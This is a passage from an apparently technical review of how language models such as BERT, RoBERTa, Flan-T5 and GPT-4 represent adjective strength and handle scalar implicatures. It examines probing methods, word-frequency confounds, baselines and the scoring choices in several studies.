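| Crowd | Wilkinson | 0.706 | 0.618 | 0.606 | 0.658 | 0.639 |
| Wilkinson | DeMelo | 0.918 | 0.787 | 0.754 | 0.721 | 0.754 |
| Wilkinson | Crowd | 0.869 | 0.803 | 0.754 | 0.721 | 0.754 |

The intensity direction does clearly better than frequency on Crowd and Wilkinson. On DeMelo, word2vec does about as well as BERT, so vectors that ignore context capture much of the order there. The choice of sentences hardly mattered. With randomly selected sentences, the direction from DeMelo again scored 0.739 on Crowd and 0.918 on Wilkinson. Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that BERT learns a word's strength in pretraining and carries it into whatever sentence the word appears in.

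A single pair of words was enough to build a useful direction. "Awesome" minus "good" scored 0.653 on DeMelo and 0.709 on Crowd, while "horrible" minus "bad" scored 0.611 and 0.648. Garí Soler and Apidianaki think the positive pair may do better partly because BERT has seen its words more often and so has better vectors for them. In the web text they used for frequency counts, "good" occurs 276 million times and "awesome" 10 million, compared with 65 million for "bad" and 4 million for "horrible". But both directions also go from a common word to a much rarer one, about 28 times rarer for the positive pair and 16 times for the negative.

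The paper describes the direction as "a pure and general representation of intensity", which goes beyond the evidence. Subtraction cancels only what two words have in common. Averaging over scales cancels the differences that vary from scale to scale but keeps those that recur. If hidden states carry information about frequency, so will the average direction, because the strongest word is the rarer one on three-quarters of the scales.

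Garí Soler and Apidianaki also applied the direction to indirect answers. If someone asks "Was it a good ad?" and hears "It was a great ad", the answer means yes, because "great" is at least as strong as "good". With the best of 12 versions of the method, a rule based on this comparison got 74.0% of 123 answers right, six more answers than always guessing yes (69.1%). The researchers applied the rule themselves, so the result doesn't show that BERT uses the direction.

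### What a random-label control would miss

Hewitt and Liang's control task detects probes that memorise labels, but the separation of training and test words already prevents that here. The researchers could still have added a random control, for instance by swapping the strongest and mildest words at random before averaging, but this would not have ruled out word frequency as an explanation. The random direction would order about half of the pairs correctly. The real direction would easily do better than that, but so would one that detected only frequency, since frequency correlates with the real order.

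Changing the sentence doesn't help much either. It can show whether a part-of-speech probe detects more than the word itself, but "gorgeous" is stronger than "pretty" in practically any sentence. A word's strength is largely fixed, as are its frequency, number of senses and length, so the main risk is that the probe detects one of those instead.

For example, suppose that two probes each order 80 of 100 pairs correctly, and that the stronger word is rarer in 75 of those pairs.

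| Method | Stronger word is rarer (75 pairs) | Stronger word is more common (25 pairs) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe A | 60 correct (80%) | 20 correct (80%) | 80 |
| Probe B | 75 correct (100%) | 5 correct (20%) | 80 |
| Frequency alone | 75 correct (100%) | 0 correct (0%) | 75 |

Probe A is equally accurate on pairs where word frequency predicts the right answer and pairs where it predicts the wrong one. Probe B gives the answer that frequency predicts on 95 of the 100 pairs. The probes have the same total score, so the researcher has to report accuracy separately for the two groups of pairs to show this difference.

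Garí Soler and Apidianaki report only totals, but these limit how much of the results frequency can explain. On Wilkinson, the direction from DeMelo ordered 56 of the 61 pairs correctly and frequency ordered 46. Even if the direction got all of those 46 right, it must also have got right 10 of the 15 that frequency got wrong. It therefore detected something besides frequency on this small dataset. For Crowd, the same calculation guarantees only 44 correct answers among the 130 pairs that frequency got wrong, which is compatible with a probe that relies heavily on frequency.

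### Measuring what hidden states add to frequency

*Conditional probing* offers a more precise comparison, here with word frequency as the baseline. One probe gets only the frequencies of the two words, and a second gets the frequencies and the hidden states. With B for the baseline information, h for the hidden states and Y for which word is stronger, the information that the hidden states add is

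I_V(h → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, h)

where V is again the family of allowed probes. In the example above, we can treat each probe's answer as if it were all that the hidden states provide. Frequency alone gives 0.19 bits of information about each pair:

| Probe | Information alone (bits) | Minus frequency's 0.19 bits | Added to frequency (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
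| B | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

Subtracting the baseline gives the same result for both probes, but the conditional measure shows that Probe A adds about twice as much as Probe B. When Probe A and frequency agree, they are right in 60 out of 65 cases, so Probe A's agreement is useful confirmation. When Probe B and frequency agree, they are right in 75 out of 95 cases, but they agree so often that Probe B's agreement provides little confirmation.

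Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can also hide information completely. *Conditional probing* gives the example of hidden states that encode part of speech only for words whose identity doesn't determine it. These hidden states supply exactly what a word-identity baseline lacks, but a probe on them would score below that baseline because ambiguous words are fairly rare.

If the baseline is the starting vectors, as in the part-of-speech experiments, the hidden states could add almost nothing even if BERT represented adjective strength perfectly, because the starting vectors already identify the word, and knowing the word is nearly enough to know its strength. A better baseline for this question would include frequency, number of senses and other correlates of strength, but not the word's identity. The frequency counts also need to be accurate. Counts from web text only approximate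 how often BERT saw each word in training, so the hidden states could seem to add information about strength when they only record frequency more accurately.

Hidden states failed this kind of test in a study of medical claims. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, trained linear probes on the hidden states of 22 models to predict whether the evidence for a claim was high, moderate, low or very low in strength. The median AUROC was 0.72, well above the result for shuffled labels. But a simple classifier using only the words and letter sequences in each claim reached 0.79, and adding the hidden states improved its result for none of the 22 models. The probes' median accuracy was 47.0%, below the 48.5% from always answering "low". These results give no sign that the probes detected more than the wording of the claims,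 though the models may still represent the strength of evidence in some form.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, reverse the direction of probing. Their encoding probe predicts the hidden states from a list of known features:

1. Fit a linear regression that predicts each hidden state from all the features together.
2. Measure the unexplained variance, which is the share of the variation in the hidden states that the regression fails to predict.
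3. Remove one feature, fit the regression again and see how much the unexplained variance rises.

If two features overlap, removing one leaves the other to explain the variance they share. The resulting rise in unexplained variance therefore measures only what the removed feature contributes on its own. Shen and colleagues modeled BERT's hidden states using grammatical features and word vectors that ignore context. Removing the grammatical features raised the unexplained variance, so the hidden states carry some grammatical information that the word vectors don't account for. Removing the word vectors raised it more.

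A property can be easy to decode and still contribute little. In the speech model wav2vec2, ordinary probes identified the speaker 94.5% of the time and the speech sound 70.3% of the time. These scores can't be compared directly because the two tasks have different numbers of labels. The encoding probe measures both properties on the same scale, where speech sounds contributed more than speaker identity.

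A researcher could apply the method to adjectives by predicting hidden states from each adjective's strength, frequency, number of senses and scale topic, then repeating the prediction without strength. A rise in unexplained variance would be evidence that the hidden states encode strength and not only its correlates. The rise might be tiny even if a probe could read strength perfectly, because strength may take up only one of BERT's 768 dimensions. Shen and colleagues warn that a feature's measured contribution also depends on how many numbers represent it, and that the method doesn't show whether the model uses the feature. Like conditional probing, the method controls only for correlates that the researcher includes.

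### Separating grammaticality from probability

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, faced a similar problem with whole sentences. Grammatical sentences are usually more probable than ungrammatical ones, so a probe for grammaticality might detect only the probability the model assigns to a sentence. Their probe resembles the intensity direction. It subtracts the average hidden state of ungrammatical sentences from that of grammatical ones and classifies new sentences by where they fall along the resulting direction.

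Li and Kim tested whether their probe detected probability rather than grammaticality by reversing the usual correlation between the two in the examples they used to build it. They took grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that detected probability would learn to treat improbable sentences as grammatical, so it should do badly on ordinary test sentences. Across 25 models, the largest drop in accuracy was 3.19 percentage points, and some models improved. Probability therefore can't explain most of what the probe detects.

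Li and Kim also tested whether the probe detects implausible or otherwise odd sentences. Average accuracy fell by only 1.06 points when they moved from plausible test sentences to implausible ones. They then built directions for properties such as plausibility and truth, and removed them from the grammaticality direction with the same projection that INLP applies to hidden states. The probe still worked almost as well as before. When they instead removed the average direction built from other grammaticality datasets, accuracy fell to chance, so the procedure can remove a signal when there is one. Although the probe passed these controls, it classified only about 67% of English sentences correctly in five of the strongest models, where guessing would give 50%.

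Both tests would work for adjectives. The mildest word is not the more frequent one on about a quarter of the 187 scales, so around 45 scales could be used to build an intensity direction with the correlation removed or reversed. This should be enough, since a single pair already produced a useful direction. If the new direction still ranked "gorgeous" above "pretty", frequency could not be the reason. The second test could use the tied adjectives in DeMelo and Crowd, which are equally strong but often differ in frequency. Subtracting the vector of the more common word in each pair from that of the rarer one would give a direction that reflects frequency but little intensity. The researcher could then remove this direction from d and rank the adjectives again.

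### Adjective strength in textual inference

A model that encodes strength should judge that "The rod is gigantic" entails "The rod is big", but not the reverse. Despite its title, *Adjective Scale Probe* (Liu, Xiang and Ding, 2023) used behavioural tests to check this. It gave BERT, its successor DeBERTa and T0 eight sets of questions about whether one sentence entails another. BERT and DeBERTa had already learned to judge entailment from a large general dataset. All the models tended to accept that a big rod is gigantic. On each of the eight tests, the best model scored at most 10 points higher than always giving the most common answer would.

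A second task tested whether the models could place adjectives on a numerical scale. Told that a 120 cm rod is long and an 80 cm rod is short, people concluded that any rod above 120 cm is long, and some also accepted lengths slightly below it. The models mostly accepted only the exact number in the premise. Liu and colleagues found no significant correlation between the models' performance on this task and their numerical reasoning, so weak numerical reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain the failure.

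They then trained BERT and DeBERTa on 6,000 of these questions, using only half of the adjectives. On pairs made from the other half, the models then judged which adjective entails the other with almost 100% accuracy. The training examples couldn't have taught the models how strong those adjectives are, so the models probably learned this in pretraining. They could again have used frequency as a shortcut, by learning that rarer adjectives entail more common ones, but this rule would reach only about 75% if frequency is right about as often here as on the scales above. The near-perfect accuracy is therefore better evidence than the intensity direction was that pretraining teaches models about strength itself. It doesn't show that the models could use this information before the extra training, and even afterwards they failed most of the entailment tests that the training had left out.

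Newer models do much better without special training. In *MASP*, Gao, Ding and Liu (2025) gave a similar numerical task to 11 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. For unmodified English adjectives, the correlation between the models' answers and people's ranged from 0.80 to 0.96. Most models also required more height for "very tall" than for "tall". They did worse with words that weaken an adjective. People applied phrases like "slightly tall" mainly to plants of around 110 cm, while the models' acceptance of these phrases rose with height.

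*Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026), a study of how a language model turns words into numbers, tested ten intensity words without context and found a similar lack of fine distinctions. The model's numbers broadly followed the expected order, with a rank correlation of 0.845, but "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all produced 0.50.

People and models may have answered differently in Gao and colleagues' study partly because they were asked different questions. People gave the lower and upper limits of a range, while the models judged one height at a time. Setting an upper limit requires deciding where "slightly tall" stops. A model that accepts a 140 cm plant as "slightly tall" may be treating the phrase as "at least slightly tall", much as "some" literally means "at least some".

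## Lexical knowledge and scalar diversity in eight language models

Someone can know that "certain" is stronger than "likely" and still misjudge what a speaker means by "likely". In 2024, Lin and colleagues tested language models on both and concluded that the models know a lot about adjective scales, but that this knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgement about which scales lead people to draw an implicature.

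The study used three kinds of test, and no model took all three:

| Models | Parameters | Hidden states | Phrase templates | Implicature questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and RoBERTa, base and large | 110 to 354 million | yes | yes | no |
| Falcon | 7 billion | no | yes | yes |
| Flan-T5, xl and xxl | 3.5 and 11 billion | no | yes | yes |
| GPT-4 | not public | no | yes | yes |

The eight models date from 2023 or earlier, and the results apply only to them. Lin and colleagues asked the implicature questions only of the four models trained to follow instructions. Only the templates were used with all eight, so any link between the hidden states and the implicature answers depends on the templates. This was unavoidable for GPT-4, which is closed, but Lin and colleagues could have read the hidden states of Falcon and Flan-T5, which are open models.

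### Matching adjectives to scales

The first lexical test concerned scale membership, such as whether "warm" belongs with the temperature words. Lin and colleagues used the DeMelo, Crowd and Wilkinson datasets and the sentences Garí Soler and Apidianaki had selected. They represented each half-scale by the sum of the hidden states of its weakest and strongest words, so for the half-scale adequate, fine, fitting, good, they added the hidden states of "adequate" and "good". They then ranked all the half-scales in the dataset by cosine similarity to each adjective.

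The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which averages 1 divided by the rank of the correct half-scale. If the correct half-scale ranks first for one adjective, second for another and fourth for a third, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4) / 3 = 0.58. A random ranking would score about 0.06 on DeMelo and Crowd, and 0.17 on Wilkinson, which has only 21 half-scales.

The baseline was fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. The table also shows a variant from the paper's appendix that averages each adjective's similarities to the other words on a half-scale.

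| Vectors | DeMelo, endpoints | Crowd, endpoints | Wilkinson, endpoints | DeMelo, all others | Crowd, all others | Wilkinson, all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.842 | 0.716 | 0.983 | 0.748 | 0.445 | 0.958 |
| BERT-base | 0.829 | 0.797 | 0.997 | 0.660 | 0.461 | 0.941 |
| BERT-large | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.997 | 0.707 | 0.481 | 0.938 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.668 | 0.705 | 0.906 | 0.342 | 0.203 | 0.612 |
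| RoBERTa-large | 0.777 | 0.757 | 0.977 | 0.535 | 0.326 | 0.856 |

Lin and colleagues write that the models mostly outperform fastText, but with the endpoint method they do so in only six of 12 comparisons. BERT-large is ahead on all three datasets, by 0.011 on DeMelo, 0.014 on Wilkinson and almost 0.09 on Crowd. However, Lin and colleagues reported the best of its 24 layers for each dataset, while fastText has no layers to choose from. Scale membership is clearly decodable from BERT, but on DeMelo and Wilkinson a fixed vector for each word supports nearly the same result, so these two datasets give little evidence that BERT's hidden states add anything to word identity.

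The endpoint method also has a flaw that raises the scores. When the tested adjective is itself the weakest or strongest word, it forms half of the vector that it has to match. Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and that c is the cosine similarity between the tested word and the other endpoint. The word's similarity to its own scale vector is then

(1 + c) / √(2 + 2c) = √((1 + c) / 2)

If the two endpoints are unrelated, c is 0 and the similarity is still 0.71. A rival half-scale whose endpoints both have a similarity of 0.5 to the tested word, and to each other, reaches only 0.58. The word would match its own half-scale even though the rival's endpoints are closer to it in meaning than its own half-scale's other endpoint is. If the word's two vectors come from different sentences, they match closely rather than perfectly, so the advantage is a little smaller. More than two-thirds of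 the adjectives in Wilkinson are endpoints, because its 61 pairs are on 21 half-scales, which have fewer than three words each on average.

The variant in the appendix removes this advantage. BERT-large falls from 0.805 to 0.481 on Crowd, and fastText beats all four models on DeMelo and Wilkinson. Lin and colleagues take the lower scores as a sign that the endpoints represent a scale better than all its words do. That may be part of the reason, but the variant changes two things at once, and the scores would also fall if the endpoint method had matched words with themselves. Comparing each endpoint only with the opposite endpoint would separate the two explanations. Even the lower scores are far above a random ranking, so the vectors carry information about which words belong together.

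### Ordering adjectives placed side by side

For adjective strength, Lin and colleagues used Garí Soler and Apidianaki's intensity direction but changed the input. They gave the model all the adjectives of a half-scale as one string, such as "good great wonderful awesome", instead of placing each adjective in its own sentence. They shuffled the string ten times and averaged each word's hidden states so that a word's position could not indicate its strength.

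They expected the difference between the words to become clearer this way. A person might call the same film "good" one day and "awesome" the next, while thinking both times that it deserves seven out of ten. Someone who uses both words together is probably contrasting them. The table gives the share of pairs in the right order, with the direction always taken from another dataset:

| Vectors | Input | DeMelo | Crowd | Wilkinson |
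|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | none | 0.637 | 0.685 | 0.836 |
| BERT-base | sentences | 0.646 | 0.735 | 0.902 |
| BERT-base | side by side | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.967 |
| BERT-large | sentences | 0.695 | 0.731 | 0.918 |
| BERT-large | side by side | 0.673 | 0.727 | 0.902 |
| RoBERTa-base | sentences | 0.557 | 0.645 | 0.820 |
| RoBERTa-base | side by side | 0.648 | 0.748 | 0.934 |
| RoBERTa-large | sentences | 0.595 | 0.682 | 0.836 |
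| RoBERTa-large | side by side | 0.664 | 0.752 | 0.934 |

The new input helps RoBERTa in all six comparisons and hurts BERT in five of six. Lin and colleagues were surprised that such unnatural strings generally gave better rankings than natural sentences. A string like "good awesome wonderful great" doesn't occur in Google's database of phrases from books. They suggest that the model attends mainly to the adjectives and relies little on the rest of a sentence. As evidence, they show one component of RoBERTa-base that picks out the four adjectives while processing "good" in "A is good. B is awesome. C is wonderful. D is great".

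This also changes what the probe measures, because the hidden state of "good" now depends on "awesome" and the model may be comparing the two words as it processes them. If strength can be decoded only when both words are present, it would be less useful to a listener who hears "good" alone and has to think of the alternative. However, the yes/no questions about implicature name both words, so the side-by-side input suits them better than it suits ordinary conversation.

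With side-by-side input, every model beats fastText on every dataset, although BERT-base's lead on DeMelo is only one pair out of 548. Again the scores come from the best layer, and also from the source dataset that gave the best direction. With the direction from Wilkinson instead of Crowd, BERT-base's score on DeMelo dropped from 0.639 to 0.584. The same choice of source dataset was available for fastText. Lin and colleagues did not control for word frequency, so the problem with the original intensity direction remains.

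### "Not just warm but hot"

The templates are behavioural tests. To test scale membership, Lin and colleagues gave the models phrases such as "warm or even ___" and "warm, if not ___" and collected the five most likely next words. They counted a response as correct if any of the five words was another word on the same half-scale, even a weaker one.

They tested strength with 34 templates, comparing the two possible orders of each adjective pair. A model should assign a higher probability to "good but not awesome" than to "awesome but not good". GPT-4 did not provide probabilities at the time, so they asked it which phrase was more natural and allowed the answer "none" for adjectives of equal strength.

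The main results use the best template for each model and dataset, chosen on the test data. The appendix gives a fairer version, in which each dataset is scored with the template that did best on the other two. GPT-4's scores are the same in both versions because it received a template that had worked well for other models. The fairer results are as follows, with phrase counts from Google's book database as the baseline:

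| Model | DeMelo, membership | Crowd, membership | Wilkinson, membership | DeMelo, strength | Crowd, strength | Wilkinson, strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase counts | 0.287 | 0.075 | 0.368 | 0.312 | 0.222 | 0.442 |
| BERT-base | 0.425 | 0.066 | 0.167 | 0.546 | 0.509 | 0.623 |
| BERT-large | 0.482 | 0.102 | 0.250 | 0.529 | 0.518 | 0.738 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.266 | 0.050 | 0.114 | 0.544 | 0.527 | 0.689 |
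| RoBERTa-large | 0.463 | 0.100 | 0.286 | 0.513 | 0.555 | 0.721 |
| Falcon | 0.265 | 0.045 | 0.167 | 0.451 | 0.567 | 0.607 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 0.544 | 0.177 | 0.500 | 0.648 | 0.612 | 0.754 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 0.515 | 0.156 | 0.364 | 0.564 | 0.582 | 0.770 |
| GPT-4 | 0.540 | 0.273 | 0.500 | 0.666 | 0.739 | 0.852 |

Choosing the template on the test data inflated some scores considerably. On Wilkinson, it raised BERT-base's strength score from 0.623 to 0.770 and Flan-T5-xl's from 0.754 to 0.869. Lin and colleagues say their general conclusion is unchanged, and GPT-4 does remain the strongest model overall.

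They also describe the models' information about strength as rich, because every model beats the phrase counts by a wide margin. But the phrase counts are a very weak baseline. On Wilkinson, which has no ties, they score below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because many of the phrases never occur in the database. A better baseline is the rule that the rarer word is stronger, which scores 0.575, 0.606 and 0.754 on the three datasets. Only GPT-4 clearly beats it on all three. (The models aren't necessarily using that rule, since both orders of a phrase contain the same two words.) Part of GPT-4's lead on DeMelo and Crowd may come from its option to answer "none", since both datasets contain many ties.

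Whether a model's knowledge counts as "rich" also depends on the kind of test. On most of the entailment tests by Liu and colleagues, BERT and two other models would have scored higher by always giving the most common answer.

### Whether the templates can stand in for hidden states

Lin and colleagues decided that they would treat the templates as a valid way to compare closed models if templates and hidden states ranked the open models similarly. They judged that this condition was met.

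For scale membership, the two methods rank the models in roughly the same order. RoBERTa-base comes last on all three datasets by both methods, and BERT-large comes first by both on two of them. For strength, the methods agree only on Crowd. On Wilkinson, BERT-base ranks first by its hidden states, the two RoBERTa models tie for second and BERT-large is last, while with the held-out templates BERT-large is first and BERT-base last. On DeMelo, BERT-base is last by its hidden states and first by the templates. If the templates are chosen on the test data instead, BERT-base comes first on Wilkinson by both methods, so whether the methods agree on the best model there depends on how the template is chosen. With only four models and such close scores, chance could produce either agreement or disagreement.

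Lin and colleagues report that all the models do worse when tested with templates than when their hidden states are probed, and offer three explanations. The models may store the information but be unable to apply it in complex phrases, the probe may benefit from picking the best layer, and the phrases may be too rare in the training data. They regard template scores as a lower limit on a model's knowledge. For scale membership, though, the two scores aren't comparable. The probe had to rank at most 87 half-scales, while the template required the model to choose a word from its whole vocabulary, so it could sensibly continue "warm or even ___" with a word that the dataset doesn't list.

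The templates, too, mix lexical and pragmatic information. "Good but not awesome" states the inference that a listener may draw from "good". In *The role of relevance for scalar diversity*, Pankratz and van Tiel (2021) searched a collection of 16.8 billion words and punctuation marks from the web and counted how often weak adjectives occurred with stronger ones in phrases such as "X but not Y", "X or even Y" and "X, if not Y". People drew more implicatures from adjectives that occurred in such phrases more often. A model that has learned these phrases well has therefore learned both which word is stronger and something about when speakers contrast the two.

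### 152 questions about what Mary thinks

The human answers for the second half of the study came from three experiments. Each used the usual question, whether someone would conclude from a speaker's remark that the stronger statement is false, and collected about 40 answers per pair.

*Scalar Diversity, Negative Strengthening, and Adjectival Semantics* (Gotzner, Solt and Benz, 2018) tested 70 adjective pairs. *Three factors in explaining scalar diversity* (Ronai and Xiang, 2022) tested 60 scales, and Lin and colleagues used 32 of them because they consist of adjectives. Pankratz and van Tiel tested 50 pairs found using their phrase counts. They recruited nearly 2,000 people so that each would normally answer one question and could not fall into a habit. Their implicature rates ranged from 5% for emotional/sentimental to 80% for painful/deadly.

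Lin and colleagues labelled a pair "yes" if at least half of the participants had drawn the implicature:

| Set | Pairs | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronai and Xiang | 32 | 5 | 27 |
| Gotzner and colleagues | 70 | 19 | 51 |
| Pankratz and van Tiel | 50 | 13 | 37 |
| All | 152 | 37 | 115 |

Some pairs appear more than once among the 152 items. Scared/petrified, for example, is in the first two sets, with a rate of 2.5% in one and 14% in the other.

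The models' prompt began with "Imagine that your friend Mary says", followed by the remark, the question and an instruction to answer only yes or no. Lin and colleagues turned the open models' probabilities into answers in three ways. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.30, "no" 0.20 and all other words the remaining 0.50.

1. The raw method answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is at least 0.5. Here the answer is "no".
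2. The weighted method considers only the two permitted answers. The share of "yes" is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20) = 0.60, so the answer is "yes".
3. The calibrated method corrects for a general preference. It first replaces the remark and the conclusion with fillers such as "[N/A]". If the average share of "yes" is still 0.75, the model leans towards "yes" whatever the question. Dividing each share by its value on the fillers gives 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8 for "yes" and 0.40 / 0.25 = 1.6 for "no". The share of "yes" is now 0.33, and the answer is "no".

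For each open model, Lin and colleagues reported whichever method gave the best result. For GPT-4 they had only the answer, so they could not see how close a decision was or correct for a bias.

### What the F1 scores contain

A model that answers "no" to everything is right on 115 of the 152 items, or 76%. Lin and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which scores each answer separately and averages the two. The F1 for one answer is

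F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false + missed)

where "correct" counts the items that rightly received the answer, "false" those that wrongly received it and "missed" those that should have received it but didn't. For a model that always answers "no", the F1 is 0 for "yes" and 230 / 267 = 0.86 for "no", so the macro-F1 is only 0.43.

The other baseline in the table is a simple statistical model that predicts the label from how unlikely the stronger word is under GPT-2. The last column is the average across the three sets, and for each open language model it uses the same scoring method on all three.

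| Model | Ronai and Xiang's pairs | Gotzner and colleagues' pairs | Pankratz and van Tiel's pairs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0.458 | 0.421 | 0.425 | 0.435 |
| Surprisal baseline | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.688 | 0.709 |
| Falcon | 0.458 | 0.534 | 0.578 | 0.464 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 0.835 | 0.757 | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 0.897 | 0.867 | 0.726 | 0.816 |
| GPT-4 | 0.759 | 0.598 | 0.729 | 0.695 |

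GPT-4, the best model on the lexical tests, comes third of the four here, slightly behind the surprisal baseline. Flan-T5-xxl does best, although it did worse than Flan-T5-xl on most of the lexical tests.

Falcon's scores show how much the scoring method can matter. Its raw scores on the three sets are 0.458, 0.421 and 0.425, exactly what a model would score by always answering "no". With the weighted method, it scores 0.135 on the first set and 0.206 on the third, exactly what a model would score by always answering "yes". Falcon evidently gave both answers low probabilities, but gave "yes" the higher one. Its results therefore contain almost no information about how it handles different scales.

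Macro-F1 also exaggerates small differences when one label is rare. Only five of Ronai and Xiang's pairs are labelled "yes". Flan-T5-xxl's score of 0.897 means that it found all five and wrongly labelled two other pairs "yes". GPT-4's score of 0.759 is consistent with missing three of the five and making no other errors, so the gap of 0.138 corresponds to one extra error.

### Why GPT-4 answered "no"

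Lin and colleagues report that GPT-4 answered "no" on at least 90% of the items. Given that figure and its three F1 scores, it must have answered "yes" either 12 times, 11 of them correctly, or 15 times, 12 of them correctly. Either way, it missed about two-thirds of the 37 implicatures that most people drew, but it was seldom wrong when it answered "yes". Its accuracy was about 82%.

Lin and colleagues also let GPT-4 answer in its own words. They asked whether Mary, who says that something is likely, thinks it is not certain. Most people say yes. GPT-4 replied, "Not necessarily", explaining that "likely" "suggests a high probability, but it does not explicitly rule out certainty". It added that Mary might think it is certain and still call it likely.

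Everything in this reply is correct. "Likely" is literally compatible with "certain", and Mary could cancel the implicature. GPT-4 seems to have taken "Would you conclude" to mean "Does it follow". Lin and colleagues acknowledge that implicatures can be cancelled, but say that they were measuring whether models answer as people do, and that the participants were less alert to the possibility of cancellation. This is a fair standard for humanlike behaviour, and GPT-4 did not meet it. But that doesn't show that GPT-4 could not tell what Mary probably meant, because a strict reading of the question would produce the same answers.

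A model with a strict threshold may still judge very well which implicatures are more likely, and calibration can reveal this. Calibration raised Flan-T5-xl's average from 0.695 to 0.779. GPT-4 also averages 0.695, so calibration accounts for all of GPT-4's deficit against Flan-T5-xl. Flan-T5-xxl has a more secure advantage, since it averages between 0.811 and 0.816 with all three methods.

Lin and colleagues note that GPT-4 did better than Flan-T5 in an earlier study by Laura Ruis and others, which used a broader collection of implicatures. They suggest the results differ because that collection contains very few direct comparisons between adjectives, and because they gave GPT-4 no examples and did not ask it to reason first. Later models and longer reasoning may change the answers again.

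### What a majority label leaves out

The labels reduce each human rate to one of two values. The next table lists six pairs from Gotzner and colleagues, with results for an imaginary model whose probability of "yes" is always half the human rate.

| Pair | Human rate | Label | Model's probability of "yes" | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheap/free | 76% | yes | 0.38 | no |
| possible/certain | 58% | yes | 0.29 | no |
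| clean/spotless | 27% | no | 0.14 | no |
| wet/soaked | 24% | no | 0.12 | no |
| large/gigantic | 22% | no | 0.11 | no |
| scared/petrified | 14% | no | 0.07 | no |

The imaginary model ranks the pairs exactly as people do, yet it gets the same macro-F1 as a model that always answers "no". Conversely, a model could match every label and still fail to distinguish 27% from 14%. Scalar diversity is a finding about differences in degree, so a measure that can't detect them tests only part of it.

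Labels near the threshold also depend on who took part. If 45% of all speakers would draw an implicature, a sample of 40 people has roughly a one-in-three chance of producing the label "yes". Lin and colleagues chose two labels because they thought 40 people were too few to support fine distinctions. They list the loss of detail as a limitation, along with the small datasets and the possibility that the models had seen some of the test material in training. A rank correlation with the models' probabilities would have preserved more of the detail in the human rates without treating each percentage as exact.

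People and models can also give the same answer for different reasons. Gotzner and colleagues asked a second group whether "John is not brilliant" suggests that he is not intelligent. The more often this group accepted such an inference for a pair, the less often people endorsed the pair's implicature (correlation −0.62). People who hear "not brilliant" as "rather stupid" may therefore answer "no" even though they drew the implicature. GPT-4's "no" on such a pair matches the human label, but its reply about "likely" suggests a different reason, so its good results on the 115 "no" items aren't strong evidence that it understands them as people do.

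### How far the conclusion holds

Lin and colleagues state their main conclusion in a heading, "Good Lexical Semantics Does Not Entail Good Pragmatics". One model with good lexical knowledge and poor pragmatic judgement is logically enough to establish this, and GPT-4 is the only clear candidate. Falcon did badly on both lexical knowledge and pragmatic judgement, and the Flan-T5 models did fairly well on both.

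GPT-4 is a plausible example, but the study leaves two gaps. First, the lexical tests and the implicature questions used different sets of adjectives, so nobody checked whether GPT-4 could order the pairs on which it failed to draw the implicature. Its reply about "likely" suggests that it could order that pair. But it ordered only 74% of the pairs in Crowd correctly, so it may have lacked the lexical knowledge for some of the 152 items. Asking both questions about every pair would show how often GPT-4 knew the order and still gave an unhumanlike answer. Second, a strict reading of "conclude" could explain many of those answers.

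The evidence from hidden states doesn't bear on the conclusion, because it comes from four models that never answered the implicature questions. Researchers could link this evidence to the conclusion by applying the intensity direction to Flan-T5, whose hidden states are available, and comparing the result with the model's answers on the same pairs.

Lin and colleagues also try to explain why size did not predict performance. BERT was trained to judge whether one sentence follows another in a text, and they argue that Flan-T5 also learned relations between sentences, which may help a model to contrast similar words. RoBERTa had no such training, and Falcon processes only the words to the left of the current one. These are reasonable guesses, but the models differ in many other ways, and RoBERTa scores higher than BERT on Crowd when the adjectives are side by side. Lin and colleagues have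 no explanation for why Flan-T5-xxl does worse than the smaller Flan-T5 model on the lexical tests.

### Why the order of a scale can't predict its implicature rate

There is a simpler argument for part of the conclusion, and it needs no language model. Ronai and Xiang included a scale in their experiment only if it passed three tests of meaning. For warm/hot, these are:

- "Warm and even hot" is not odd.
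- "Warm but not hot" is not a contradiction.
- "Hot but not warm" is a contradiction.

All 60 scales passed, so the second word in each is stronger than the first. Because they all share this ordering, it can't explain why their implicature rates ranged from 2.5% for tired/exhausted to 95% for partially/completely.

In terms of information, let O be the order of a pair and Y its majority label. Since O is the same for every pair, its uncertainty H(O) is zero, and

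I(O; Y) ≤ H(O) = 0

The labels of the 152 items have an uncertainty of 0.80 bits per pair, and knowing which word in a pair is stronger removes none of it. A model that orders every pair correctly therefore has no advantage on the implicature questions over one that answers by a fixed rule, unless it also knows something else. Knowing which words are on the same scale doesn't help either, because the two words in each question always are.

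It would be wrong to infer that word meaning is irrelevant. Gotzner and colleagues predicted the rates of their 70 pairs mostly from lexical properties, and their regression explained 62% of the variation between pairs. Four of its estimates, on a scale where 1 means that everyone draws the implicature, were:

| Property of the pair | Change in implicature rate |
|---|---|
| The stronger word is an endpoint ("free") | +0.14 |
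| The words are negative, naming the low end of a dimension ("cheap") | +0.09 |
| The stronger word is extreme ("gigantic") | −0.21 |
| The weaker word already marks a maximum ("clean") | −0.21 |

Each additional point of distance in meaning, on a seven-point scale, added another 0.13. Cheap/free has the first two properties and large/gigantic has the third, so the model predicts a difference of 0.14 + 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.44 between them, all else being equal. The observed difference was 0.54. Clean/spotless is low despite its endpoint because "clean" can already mean completely clean, and "spotless" expresses that meaning more precisely.

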